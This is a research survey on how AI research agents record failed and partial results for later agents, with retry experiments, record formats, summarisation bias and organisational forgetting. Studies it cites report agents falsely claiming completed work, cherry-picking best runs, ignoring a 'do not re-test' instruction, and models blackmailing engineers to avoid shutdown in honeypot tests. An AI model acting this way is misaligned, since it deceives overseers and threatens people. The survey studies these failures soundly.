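| Base | Nothing (first attempt) | 31.6% | 12 |
| Retry | Nothing (fresh attempt) | 31.6% | 12 |
| Negative knowledge retry | One record of one failed attempt | 36.8% | 14 |
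| Self-debug | Raw code and errors, over up to three rounds | 44.7% | 17 |
| Deep negative knowledge retry | One record distilled from three failed rounds | 47.4% | 18 |

The task counts, calculated from the percentages, differ little between conditions. The top two methods are one task apart, which could easily be chance. The deep records also came with a fourth attempt that self-debug did not get. Wang reports that the deep record was 28% shorter than the raw feedback (795 tokens against 1,109), but this counts only the memory handed to the next agent. Over the whole process, the median task used about 101,000 tokens with deep records and 56,000 with self-debug. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a structured record beats raw logs, but it does suggest that a shorter record can do about as well, which would save money if many later agents read it.

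One task shows how a good record might help. The agent had to predict one person's brain signals from another's, and it built a neural network that took too long to run. In the next two rounds it saw the raw errors but blamed the implementation instead of the method, so it changed the batch size and the number of layers and ran out of time again. The curator treated all three attempts as the same failed approach and recommended a linear regression, which needs no lengthy training. The next agent followed the advice and passed.

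Wang's second study is more striking but much smaller. It used a recently introduced pair of equations for a wave interacting with a current that has no standard numerical treatment. Agents first ran stress tests on these equations and simpler related ones, producing 43 negative and 15 positive records. Other agents then tried three new problems, with up to three rounds for each. They solved none without records, one with only the positive records, and all three with the negative records, whether or not they also had the positive ones.

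The comparison doesn't show whether failures teach more than successes, because there were nearly three times as many negative records as positive ones, and some of the negative records contained positive advice. On one problem, the agent took from a negative record the exact amount of artificial friction that had kept the simulation stable, and noted that the earlier test had used the same starting current. That record is a useful hint about what to write down, because it contained both a warning against reusing a setting that worked for smooth waves, which was too weak by 13 orders of magnitude, and a value that did work.

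Old records could also mislead agents. Wang gave agents the same bank of records for a different wave system with four new problems. They solved two, while agents without records solved none. On a third, they followed a family of methods that had worked for the old equations but made the new ones unstable, because a term had the opposite sign. Agents given records made for the new system solved three of the four, and adding the old bank did not increase that number.

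### Readers who follow too closely, or not at all

*AdaMEM* (2026) stores only successful runs in memory, because agents over-generalise from failures or draw conflicting lessons from them. But stored successes carry a similar risk. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents on the real histories of software projects, traced some failures to agents that applied an old solution without checking whether its assumptions still held.

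An Amazon team had the opposite problem when it ran more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks to improve book recommendations (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *AutoResearch at Production Scale*). In one system, a person kept a file of findings for the agent. It included a warning that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) caused overfitting, with the instruction "do not re-test". The agent tested 100 epochs at least six times anyway, reasoning each time that the context was now different.

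The team treats this reasoning as rationalisation, and given the results it probably was. But the agent's question was sensible, because how many epochs cause overfitting depends on the amount of data and the design of the model, and a change in either could make the warning obsolete. A flat prohibition doesn't let a reader distinguish a real change from an excuse. A warning such as "Overfits after 100 epochs with this data set and this encoder" would at least let the agent check whether the data set or encoder had changed.

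### How long a failure should count

One way to handle obsolete warnings is to let them fade. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, describe a research system that extracts lessons from each run and supplies them to later ones. It ranks each lesson by a weight $w$ that halves at regular intervals:

$$w = v \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{a/h}$$

Here $v$ is the lesson's severity, between 0 and 1, $a$ is its age in days, and $h$ is the half-life, 30 days by default. After 90 days (three half-lives), a lesson keeps 12.5% of its weight, so one of the highest severity ranks below a lesson from today with a severity of 0.2. After a year it keeps about 0.02%, so with these settings almost nothing would be left by the time a typical model is replaced.

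The lessons seem to help in the short run. When Liu and colleagues removed them, the average quality of finished papers fell from 5.62 to 5.14 out of 10, and the system completed nine topics instead of ten. This test compared having lessons with having none, so it doesn't show that fading them is better than keeping them, or that 30 days is the right half-life.

The reason for letting them fade at all is that an old failure can deter people from an approach after it has become feasible. A well-known case is the perceptron, a simple learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. With two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, a single-layer perceptron outputs 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > t$, and learning adjusts the weights and the threshold $t$. It cannot compute "exactly one of the inputs is 1". That function requires

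$$0 \le t, \qquad w_1 > t, \qquad w_2 > t, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le t$$

The middle two conditions give $w_1 + w_2 > 2t$, and since $t$ is not negative, this contradicts the last one. A network with another layer avoids this contradiction because one unit can detect "at least one", another can detect "both", and a third can combine them.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general limits in *Perceptrons* (1969). They also gave their "intuitive judgment" that extending the idea to several layers would be sterile, and described confirming or rejecting that judgement as an important research problem. They had therefore recorded both a proven failure under stated conditions and an open question. Many readers remembered the pessimism but not the distinction between what was proven and what was still open. Interest in neural networks was low through the 1970s and revived strongly only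 after 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train networks with several layers.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in 1996 that the usual story overstates the book's influence. Many researchers had already moved to other kinds of AI, and some kept working on neural networks throughout. Computers of the time were also far too slow for the large networks that later succeeded, so an early retest might have failed too.

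A half-life would have removed the undeserved pessimism, but also the theorem, which is still true. The age of a failure matters less than what has changed since. In the Bayes example, a better model doesn't make an old approach more likely to be sound. It raises the chance that an attempt will succeed if the approach is sound. If a successor would succeed with 80% of sound approaches, and a weak predecessor's failure left the probability that the approach is sound at 0.28, a new attempt has about a 22% chance of success ($0.28 \times 0.8$). If the predecessor would have succeeded with 95% of sound approaches, its failure left that probability at about 0.02, and a new attempt has less than a 2% chance. If a single half-life erased both failures, both approaches would return to 0.30, which is nearly right after the weak predecessor's failure but far too high after the strong one's.

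### Giving up too early on ideas and too late on projects

How far to trust an agent's rejection of an approach also depends on how agents behave when an approach starts to fail. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further computing for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

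The agents handled the engineering well and started with ideas the authors found reasonable, but they struggled when those ideas met a setback. One agent had to find a way to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles what a model expects. It used small tests to reject all six approaches it considered within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist and spent the remaining time on a paper defending that claim. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

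The earlier formula shows how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence. Suppose each of six independent approaches has a 30% chance of being sound, and a quick test has a 10% chance of confirming a sound one. Before any tests, the chance that at least one approach is sound is 88%. After all six tests fail, it is still 86%.

Kirgis and colleagues describe the larger problem as a failure to backtrack. Both agents reran experiments and added checks, but neither started over, even though their own automated reviewer never accepted the work in about fifteen rounds of revision. They rarely used the option of giving the problem to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. So they dropped single ideas too early but kept the overall plan too long. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software had much the same problems. The evidence comes from two papers and five runs,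 including pilots, and the papers' reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The agents also had no option to submit nothing, which may have pushed them towards a negative paper.

A larger study with newer models points the same way. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026, *Into the Unknown*) gave nine AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, follow-up projects that scientists had proposed from their own work. They inspected 64 runs by hand and found insufficient backtracking in 34. Typically, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and reported the shortfall as a limitation instead of trying another approach. Admitting the shortfall is useful to a later reader only if the report also shows how little the agent tried.

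Agents may do better when they have to persist with an approach. In Station, each agent must commit to its chosen direction for a minimum period, and every 50 rounds it gets a separate prompt to reassess its work. When Du and Chung removed both mechanisms on one of the tasks, the share of findings recovered fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. They removed the mechanisms together, so it isn't clear which one matters, and they ran each version only three times. Persistence can also waste effort. One of Amazon's agents spent ten experiments in a row on an addition that brought almost no improvement.

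### Rules for trying again

A project that records its failed approaches needs a rule for when to try them again. Existing systems have several such rules, mostly meant to save effort within one project rather than to guide successors. For example, *SearchOS-V1* (2026), a system in which several agents search for information together, strengthens its "do not retry" guidance each time a failure recurs, while AutoResearchClaw lets its guidance fade.

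| Rule | When the approach gets another try | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Never | It outlasts the conditions that justified it |
| Repetition count | Less and less often as failures recur | It counts one repeated mistake as fresh evidence |
| Time decay | As the lesson ages | It forgets permanent limits as fast as temporary ones |
| Stagnation trigger | When recent work stops improving | A good old idea waits as long as progress continues |
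| Changed condition | When something named in the record changes | Somebody has to name the condition and notice the change |
| Blind attempt | On a set share of attempts, without the record | It repeats known failures |

Amazon's more expensive system uses a stagnation trigger. If the best score has improved by less than 8% over five experiments, a second agent suggests searching somewhere else. After one suggestion, the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three experiments. The trigger could just as easily send agents back to an approach that failed earlier, but Chandran and colleagues did not test this.

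Waiting for a changed condition fits the Bayes argument best, but somebody has to notice the change. *Experience Rot* (2026) studied agents that had learned to use a tool before its behaviour silently changed. They kept using the old method and reported success when it had failed. Labelling stored experience with a version number did not reliably help. Checking the result did, though it required extra calls to the model. Those experiments concerned remembered successes, but checking would also suit many remembered failures. A project could store the smallest test that shows the failure and rerun it for each new generation. For Tsit5, this might be a one-minute script that counts the solver's steps.

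Rerunning old code won't help if the original agent wasn't good enough. Someone then has to make a new attempt and should decide whether to show the new agent the record. An agent that sees the record can avoid known dead ends but may adopt a wrong diagnosis. A blind attempt takes more work but gives more independent evidence. If it fails in the same place, the old diagnosis gains support, and if it succeeds, the diagnosis was wrong. Barreto and Price used a mild version of this approach by routinely not telling GPT-5.2 that a problem was unsolved.

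Blind attempts by the same model seem to add little. Wang's retry condition was blind, and it passed 12 tasks, the same number as the first attempt. In the screw puzzle, agents without memory failed every time. A different model or a new generation is more likely to make different mistakes, although models trained on similar data will still share some. Station partly blinds new agents by cutting them off from the shared papers and messages for their first 20 rounds, but they can still read notes left by earlier agents in their own line. Du and Chung did not measure the effect of this isolation separately.

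None of these studies compares the rules on the same project. Until someone does, a reasonable policy is to keep a record of every failure, rerun the tests that take little effort with each new model, and save blind attempts for important approaches that only less capable models or people have tried. Proven limits, such as the perceptron theorem, don't need retesting as long as the record includes their exact scope.

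### The file drawer

All of this assumes that failures are recorded, and in human science many aren't. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the file-drawer problem in 1979. He imagined an extreme case in which journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% sit in researchers' file drawers.

In a 2014 study, the political scientist Annie Franco and colleagues followed social-science experiments run through a shared programme, so they knew about the ones that nobody had published. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) reports that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up at all. Much of the loss of null results therefore happens before any journal editor sees the work. Writing up a failure takes time, earns little credit, and may help a competitor.

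AI systems trained on this literature, or searching it, learn mostly from what worked. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. Many early studies supported it, but a large 2016 study across many laboratories found little sign of the effect. An AI system that retrieved only the earlier papers could propose the theory as a promising new direction. Chauhan estimates that such systems could roughly double the bias, but the estimate rests on illustrative assumptions rather than measurements of a working system.

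Wang argues that agents could break the pattern because they don't need publication credit. An agent has no career to harm, so a developer can assign it to document failures all day. Kirgis and colleagues found some support for this. The agents started with attractive claims but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them, and the researchers found no hidden experiments. Seven of the eleven collaborators who answered had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick results.

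However, training can create a pressure that resembles the human motive. Developers reward models for succeeding at tasks, and a report of success can earn the reward whether or not it is true. Lee and colleagues found that 114 of their 135 submissions failed an integrity check, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never completed. Claude Opus 4.8, the model in Kirgis's main experiments, made such claims in 9 of 15 submissions. The set-up may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since Kirgis's lead agent had instructions to double-check its subagents and caught five cases of invented or misreported results. Newer models also did better. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers and falsely claimed to have completed work in only one.

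Agents can also create a file drawer of unreported results without fabricating anything. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes an evaluation, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each data set, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. If 20 runs differ only by random noise, the best will on average beat the mean by almost 1.9 standard deviations. A reader who sees only that run will mistake the noise for an improvement. In InnovationEval, little of the claimed improvement remained once evaluators removed the selection. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) concludes, however, that whether agents select results for significance depends on both the model and the context.

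People also decide what happens to an agent's failures. A company may keep them private because sharing them would save a rival money. Even a public project can have reasons to leave them out. Epoch AI, for example, stopped displaying failed attempts.

The most dependable safeguard is probably to have the harness record every run automatically, so that the agent doesn't choose what to keep. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) requires the systems it tests for selective reporting to keep a version-controlled log of every trial. AutoResearchClaw stores every measured value in a registry that the writing agent can read but not change, and rejects papers whose main results don't match it. When Liu and colleagues switched this check off, three of the five accepted papers contained numbers that weren't in any record. Such a check catches invented values but not omitted ones, so the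 report also has to state how many runs the agent made.

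## How to record partial evidence for a later reader

A complete log shows what an agent did, but a later reader also needs to know how far to trust its results. Someone who opened the solver project's log a year later might find that the code agreed with CLASS. They might have to read everything else in the project to learn that the agent had tried only one setting of the cosmological parameters, or that somebody had since found a mistake in the comparison.

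### The five fields of a record

Gao and colleagues propose a format that would keep this information next to the finding. Theirs is a position paper with a research agenda, and they have not built or tested a system that works this way. They write one unit of knowledge as

$$\kappa = (c, f, C, \pi, \rho)$$

The letters stand for content, form, conditions, provenance and status. A record of the solver finding might look like this:

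| Field | What belongs in it | Solver example |
|---|---|---|
| Content, $c$ | The claim | The solver's output agrees with CLASS |
| Form, $f$ | How the record stores the claim | A sentence, linked to a table of differences |
| Conditions, $C$ | Where the claim holds, and known exceptions | One setting of the cosmological parameters, with no others tested |
| Provenance, $\pi$ | Who or what produced it, and from which sources | An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, with the run and the code version |
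| Status, $\rho$ | Observed, inferred or hypothesised, with confidence, checks and version | Observed once, not repeated |

Converting a finding from one form to another loses information. A sentence based on a table of differences, for example, may keep a single number and drop the units and column headings. Gao and colleagues would leave each item in its original form and link the items that express the same claim.

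The status field separates observations from inferences and guesses. If the agent writes that the fault probably lies in the early universe's change from plasma to gas, that is a hypothesis, however confident it sounds. Gao and colleagues warn against treating a model's prediction as an observed fact. The two are easy to confuse when both appear as fluent sentences in the same log.

For partial evidence, one more thing is worth recording. Confidence in a finding differs from how strongly that finding supports an answer. It can be certain that the solver agreed with CLASS at one setting and still doubtful that the code is correct. A likelihood ratio measures the support:

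$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{code correct})}{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{code faulty})}$$

Suppose correct code would agree 95% of the time. Faulty code might agree at one setting 60% of the time, because many faults show up only at other settings. The ratio of these two probabilities is about 1.6, so agreement at that setting raises a 50% belief that the code is correct to 61%. If faulty code would agree at ten widely spaced settings only 5% of the time, agreement at all ten would raise the same belief to 95%. Few people can estimate such numbers well, but a writer can at least say how likely the same result would have been if the favoured answer were wrong. A reader who started with different beliefs can then judge the evidence independently.

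### Five rules for changing records

A program can introduce errors when it merges an accurate record with others, shortens it or draws a conclusion from it. Gao and colleagues therefore propose five rules for all such operations.

Every derived record must keep links to the records it came from. If an agent condenses twenty test runs into "the solver is accurate" and drops the links, a later reader can't find out that all twenty used the same setting.

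Only independent sources should count as additional support. Suppose one report has a likelihood ratio of 2, and nine other notes repeat it. Starting from even odds, the report raises the probability to 67%. A program that treats all ten as independent multiplies the odds by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ and arrives at 99.9%. This could easily happen when several agents each summarize the same progress file.

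A merge must not combine items with different roles, types or units. One agent might record an error of 0.1 meaning a percentage, while another records 0.1 meaning a fraction. A program that treats the two errors as equal misses a hundredfold difference.

A summary must not drop a claim's conditions, exceptions or status without noting the omission. It may widen a claim only if the evidence covers the wider scope, and it may not present a guess as an observation. Gao and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant whose user doesn't want work reminders in the evening. Without the evening condition, the assistant's memory would record that the user dislikes talking about work.

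Finally, a retraction must reach every conclusion that depends on the retracted source. Suppose somebody discovers that an agent ran CLASS with the wrong settings and withdraws the comparison. Another note had used that comparison to conclude that the later stage of the calculation was sound. If this note stays unchanged, the next agent may never look for the fault there. If notes link to their sources, a program can flag every conclusion that used the comparison. Somebody then has to review each flagged conclusion, because it may have other support.

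Software can check whether links exist and units match. It is much harder to decide whether a set of experiments covers a wider claim, or whether two laboratories that used the same data count as independent. The rules make these judgements visible, but someone still has to make them.

### How summaries lose the limits of a finding

Later readers will often see a summary before the full record. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested how well language models preserve the scope of a finding. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full clinical articles.

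A conclusion counted as broad if it made a general claim without saying how many or which people it covered, described a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's version omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group.

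The researchers tried two prompts on the 100 medical abstracts, a plain request for a summary and one that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. The original abstracts contained 20 broad conclusions.

| Model | Broad conclusions, plain request | Broad conclusions, accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

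Asking for accuracy made most models worse, and nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models tested. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to zero reduced those odds by 76%. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 40 broad conclusions, came very close to a significant difference.

Human experts had also summarised the 100 clinical articles for a medical digest, and their conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. But the experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have drawn broader conclusions.

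The study measured whether claims lost their limits, not whether they lost hedges such as "may" and "suggests". Many of the broader claims still contained hedges. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether the broader claims were true. All the models they tested date from March 2025 or earlier, and there seems to be no direct replication with newer ones.

Related work suggests that the problem persists. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that a language model usually judged a paper's main result stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion. The study used one model and one publisher's journals. Some hedges also disappear before anyone summarizes the paper. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedges in machine-learning and language-processing abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language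 models came into wide use. AI-assisted writing could explain the drop, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish the cause.

A later reader can misunderstand a claim even when its wording hasn't changed. According to *Generics in science communication* (2026), laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unquantified scientific claims differently. A writer who means "in this sample" should therefore include those words.

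Small losses add up when each generation summarises the previous generation's summary. If each rewrite has an independent 20% chance of dropping a condition, the chance that the condition survives five rewrites is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. If the chance of loss is 5% per rewrite, the condition survives 77% of the time. A project can avoid this by making every new summary from the original record. A separate field for conditions should also help, because a program can at least detect when the field is empty.

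### A record for a real question

Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Developers can't train on every situation, so they need to know what makes good behaviour carry over to ones unlike the training cases. The evidence so far is partial, and much of it comes from older models.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a known failure in Claude, which sometimes misbehaved in fictional tests called honeypots. These tests give a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted similar temptations. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three honeypot tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also discussed the ethics of the situation, the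 rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of such examples.

The team then tried conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The resulting model also did better on an automated audit for misbehaviour in many other situations.

Training on cases like those in the blackmail test improved results on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the problem was solved.

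In one experiment in *Teaching Claude Why*, training on advice conversations barely reduced the rate of misbehaviour, from 22% to 19%, unless Claude had first rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The benefit therefore depended on what the rewriting added. It may have added better reasons, which would fit the explanation the title suggests, that models generalise better when they learn the reasons for good behaviour. But it could also have improved the responses in other ways.

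Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with small Claude models, the benefit of training on constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

The evidence in December was less encouraging. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

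Other evidence points in the opposite direction. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

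A record should use the wording of a study's results, because titles and introductions can leave out a finding's limits. The study's title restricts its claim to "well-characterized" failures. The title of Anthropic's August announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), omits that restriction and adds "reliably", although the text describes the ten categories. There is a similar mismatch in the post by Kutasov and colleagues, who tried adding descriptions of software tools to training conversations for tasks that didn't require any. They say in the introduction that this "substantially reduced" misbehaviour, but in the results they describe a "small but significant improvement" in how quickly the model improved.

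The record could begin with these entries:

- Question: What makes alignment training carry over to situations unlike the training cases?
- Possible answers: Learning reasons as well as actions, better example responses of any kind, different expectations about how AIs behave, or more varied training situations. Several of these may contribute.
- Evidence against: Good behaviour in cases that resemble the test does not seem to be enough.
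- Next test: Train a current model on two sets of equally good responses that differ only in whether they give reasons. Then audit it in situations that neither set covers.
- Last revised: 5 December 2026.

The evidence would follow, with each finding as a separate unit. All of these are in text form.

| Content | Conditions | Provenance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on test-like cases improves the test score but not separate audits | Honeypot tests, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Kutasov and colleagues | Observed. **Older models, may not hold for newer ones** |
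| Adding ethical reasoning to such cases lowers misbehaviour to 3%, against 15% without it | Average of three honeypot tests, Claude Sonnet 4 | Kutasov and colleagues | Observed. **Older model, may not hold for newer ones** |
| Advice to users works as well with far less data, and does better in a wider audit | Same three tests and an early version of the audit, Claude Sonnet 4 | Kutasov and colleagues | Observed, cause unclear. **Older model, may not hold for newer ones** |
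| Documents and stories cut blackmail from 65% to 19% | Blackmail test only, Sonnet- or Haiku-class model | Kutasov and colleagues | Observed. **Older model, may not hold for newer ones** |
| Unneeded tools and more varied instructions speed up improvement slightly | Honeypot tests, base model of Claude Sonnet 4 | Kutasov and colleagues | Observed. **Older model, may not hold for newer ones** |
| Fixes for ten known failures carry over to other tests and larger models | Failures that public benchmarks can measure, training runs of about 30 minutes on one chip | Chen and colleagues | Observed, not shown for the largest models |
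| Alignment training often generalises poorly | Claude, especially attempts to shape its character | Lindsey | Researcher's judgement, December 2026 |

The two results can't be used to rank the methods, because they were measured under different conditions. The 3% from ethical reasoning is an average over three tests, down from 22%, while the 19% from documents and stories comes from the blackmail test alone, down from 65%. Without these conditions in the record, a reader might compare the 3% with the 19% and conclude that ethical reasoning works better.

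The provenance column also shows that five of the seven findings come from one post and the other two come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. The findings therefore have fewer than seven independent sources, and a replication at another laboratory would add more than another result from the same group.

Kutasov and colleagues report that they used these techniques on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements. But they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale, so the warnings about older models should stay. Retesting a newer model may not settle the matter either. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An audit that relies on what a model writes could therefore miss more, which would make the same good score weaker evidence than before.

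The last two findings may not conflict. Chen and colleagues' agents each worked on several benchmarks for the same failure at once, which might have favoured methods that generalise. This is a guess, so a record that includes it should label it as a hypothesis.

### Whether records are worth the upkeep

Somebody has to keep such a record current, and earlier attempts to maintain large stores of knowledge were expensive. Cyc, a hand-built database of common sense, needed a large investment and remained incomplete. Wikidata, a public database of facts, grew much larger but depends on people continuing to work on it. Gao and colleagues reply that programs can now collect knowledge automatically, and cite a project that extracted more than 900 million items from over 50 million documents. Automatic collection makes records easier to create but not to maintain, since each extra record may need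 correcting.

A simpler alternative is to keep the raw logs and let a capable agent search and analyse them when a question comes up. Gao and colleagues propose testing this by giving two agents the same model, raw logs and budget, but giving only one of them the processed records as well. Nobody has yet reported running this test. They expect the processed records to help through reuse, through retractions that reach later conclusions, and through handing knowledge to a different model, but not to improve the answer to every question.

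Whether a record pays for itself depends on how often people use it. Let $w$ be the cost of writing it, $m$ the yearly upkeep, $n$ the number of uses per year, $s$ the saving per use, and $T$ the number of years. The record is worth keeping if

$$n\,s\,T > w + m\,T$$

Each of Wang's distilled failure records saved its reader 314 tokens, but the whole process used about 45,000 extra tokens per task. About 140 later readers would have to use a record to save that many tokens, even with no upkeep. Fewer readers would be needed to offset the writing alone, because the total includes an extra attempt at the task. Still, most minor findings will never have 140 readers.

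Recording a partial finding can save much more work than keeping the document short. A developer who learns that training on test-like cases may not generalise could avoid a wasted training run and the audits needed to discover the problem. It therefore makes sense to put more effort into recording findings that would take more work to reproduce. Software can record the model, date, code version and run for every finding with almost no effort. For the findings that are hardest to reproduce, people or agents can also write out the conditions and explain how the result bears on the question. They can leave most retesting until somebody wants to rely on the result. They should record retractions immediately, because someone reading a later conclusion has no reason to suspect that its source has been withdrawn.

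## How organisations forget, and how some have tried not to

Organisations are usually responsible for keeping records current, but they lose knowledge too, sometimes while they still have the relevant documents. Management researchers have tried to measure how fast this happens. Auditors and accident investigators have described individual cases in more detail, and a few institutions have designed ways to prevent it.

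### Where an organisation keeps what it knows

In *Organizational Memory* (1991), James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson listed five places inside an organisation where knowledge of its past can remain, and added the archives that outsiders keep. In a team that worked on the Boltzmann solver, they might look like this:

| Place | What it contains | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | What people remember and can do | A researcher who recalls why the agent dropped Tsit5 |
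| Culture | Shared ways of seeing a problem | A habit of distrusting agreement at a single setting |
| Transformations | Procedures that turn inputs into outputs | A template that selects Kvaerno5 by default |
| Structures | Roles, and what people expect of whoever fills them | A post whose holder checks the progress file |
| Ecology | The physical workplace and equipment | The machines on which the old code still runs |
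| External archives | What outsiders keep | A former colleague's copy of the code |

Each place can fail while the others still work. If the researcher leaves, the template still selects Kvaerno5, but a newcomer tidying it up may see no reason for the setting and remove it. The word "memory" can also mislead, because an organisation has no single mind. One department may have a document that another needs and has never heard of.

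Martin de Holan and Phillips (2004), in *Remembrance of Things Past?*, used case studies of international business alliances to classify types of organisational forgetting, which had received less attention than learning. They distinguished accidental from intentional forgetting, and forgetting new knowledge from forgetting knowledge the organisation has long relied on. *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, presents the first distinction for managers.

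| | New knowledge | Established knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Failure to capture: a result never gets beyond the people who found it | Memory decay: people stop using a skill and lose it |
| Intentional | Avoiding bad habits: the organisation declines to adopt a partner's practice | Unlearning: it drops a practice that no longer helps |

A team that changes models needs to intentionally forget advice that suited only the old one. But whoever deletes that advice from the solver's progress file could easily delete the finding about stiff equations by accident.

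### How fast knowledge fades

Nobody can observe an organisation's knowledge directly, so economists infer it from productivity. A common model is

$$K(t) = \lambda K(t-1) + q(t-1)$$

where $K(t)$ is the stock of knowledge at the start of month $t$, $q$ is monthly output, and $\lambda$ is the share of knowledge that survives from one month to the next. If $\lambda = 1$, nothing fades and $K$ is simply everything the organisation has ever produced. If $\lambda$ is smaller, recent production counts for more. Researchers then estimate how output depends on hours worked, $H$, and on knowledge,

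$$\log q(t) = a + \alpha \log H(t) + \gamma \log K(t)$$

and look for the value of $\lambda$ that fits the data best.

In 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated how much knowledge American shipyards retained from month to month while building Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. Their best-known estimate is $\lambda = 0.75$, meaning that a yard kept 75% of its knowledge each month. At that rate, a yard that launched ten ships a month would never have more than 40 ships' worth of knowledge, because $10/(1-0.75) = 40$. If it stopped building, about 3% of that would be left after a year, because $0.75^{12} \approx 0.03$. They also found that yards that opened later started out more productive than the early yards had, but yards didn't seem to benefit from what other yards learned once they were running.

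The 3% figure has not held up well. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to primary sources in the US National Archives and allowed for changes in the mix of ships. This matters because a yard that switches to a harder design looks as if it has forgotten something. Thompson found much slower forgetting than earlier studies had, and possibly none at all. César Hidalgo's book *The Infinite Alphabet* (2025), which kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes, gives monthly losses for both studies, and they lead to very different results after a year without production:

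| Estimate | Monthly loss | Knowledge left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, fastest | 25% | 3% |
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, slowest | 15% | 14% |
| Thompson, fastest | 6% | 48% |
| Thompson, slowest in Hidalgo's range | 3% | 69% |
| Thompson, if forgetting is zero | 0% | 100% |

Hidalgo concludes that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That fits a loss of 6% a month, but at 3% a month, losing half would take nearly two years.

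Later research on aircraft factories also cast doubt on an influential study that had found substantial forgetting at Lockheed. Clement (2011) recounts in *Is forgetting a problem?* that the economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski examined costs around strikes at Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas. Costs rose slightly and soon returned to normal. When the economists added strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft to their model, forgetting explained much less. However, managers and supervisors kept working during the strikes, so this evidence only covers factories that temporarily lost some of their staff.

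Other industries do show losses. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, found that staff turnover did about twice as much damage in ambulance companies as the fading of individual skills. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* found that forgetting affected the gains from 2,732 quality-improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer.

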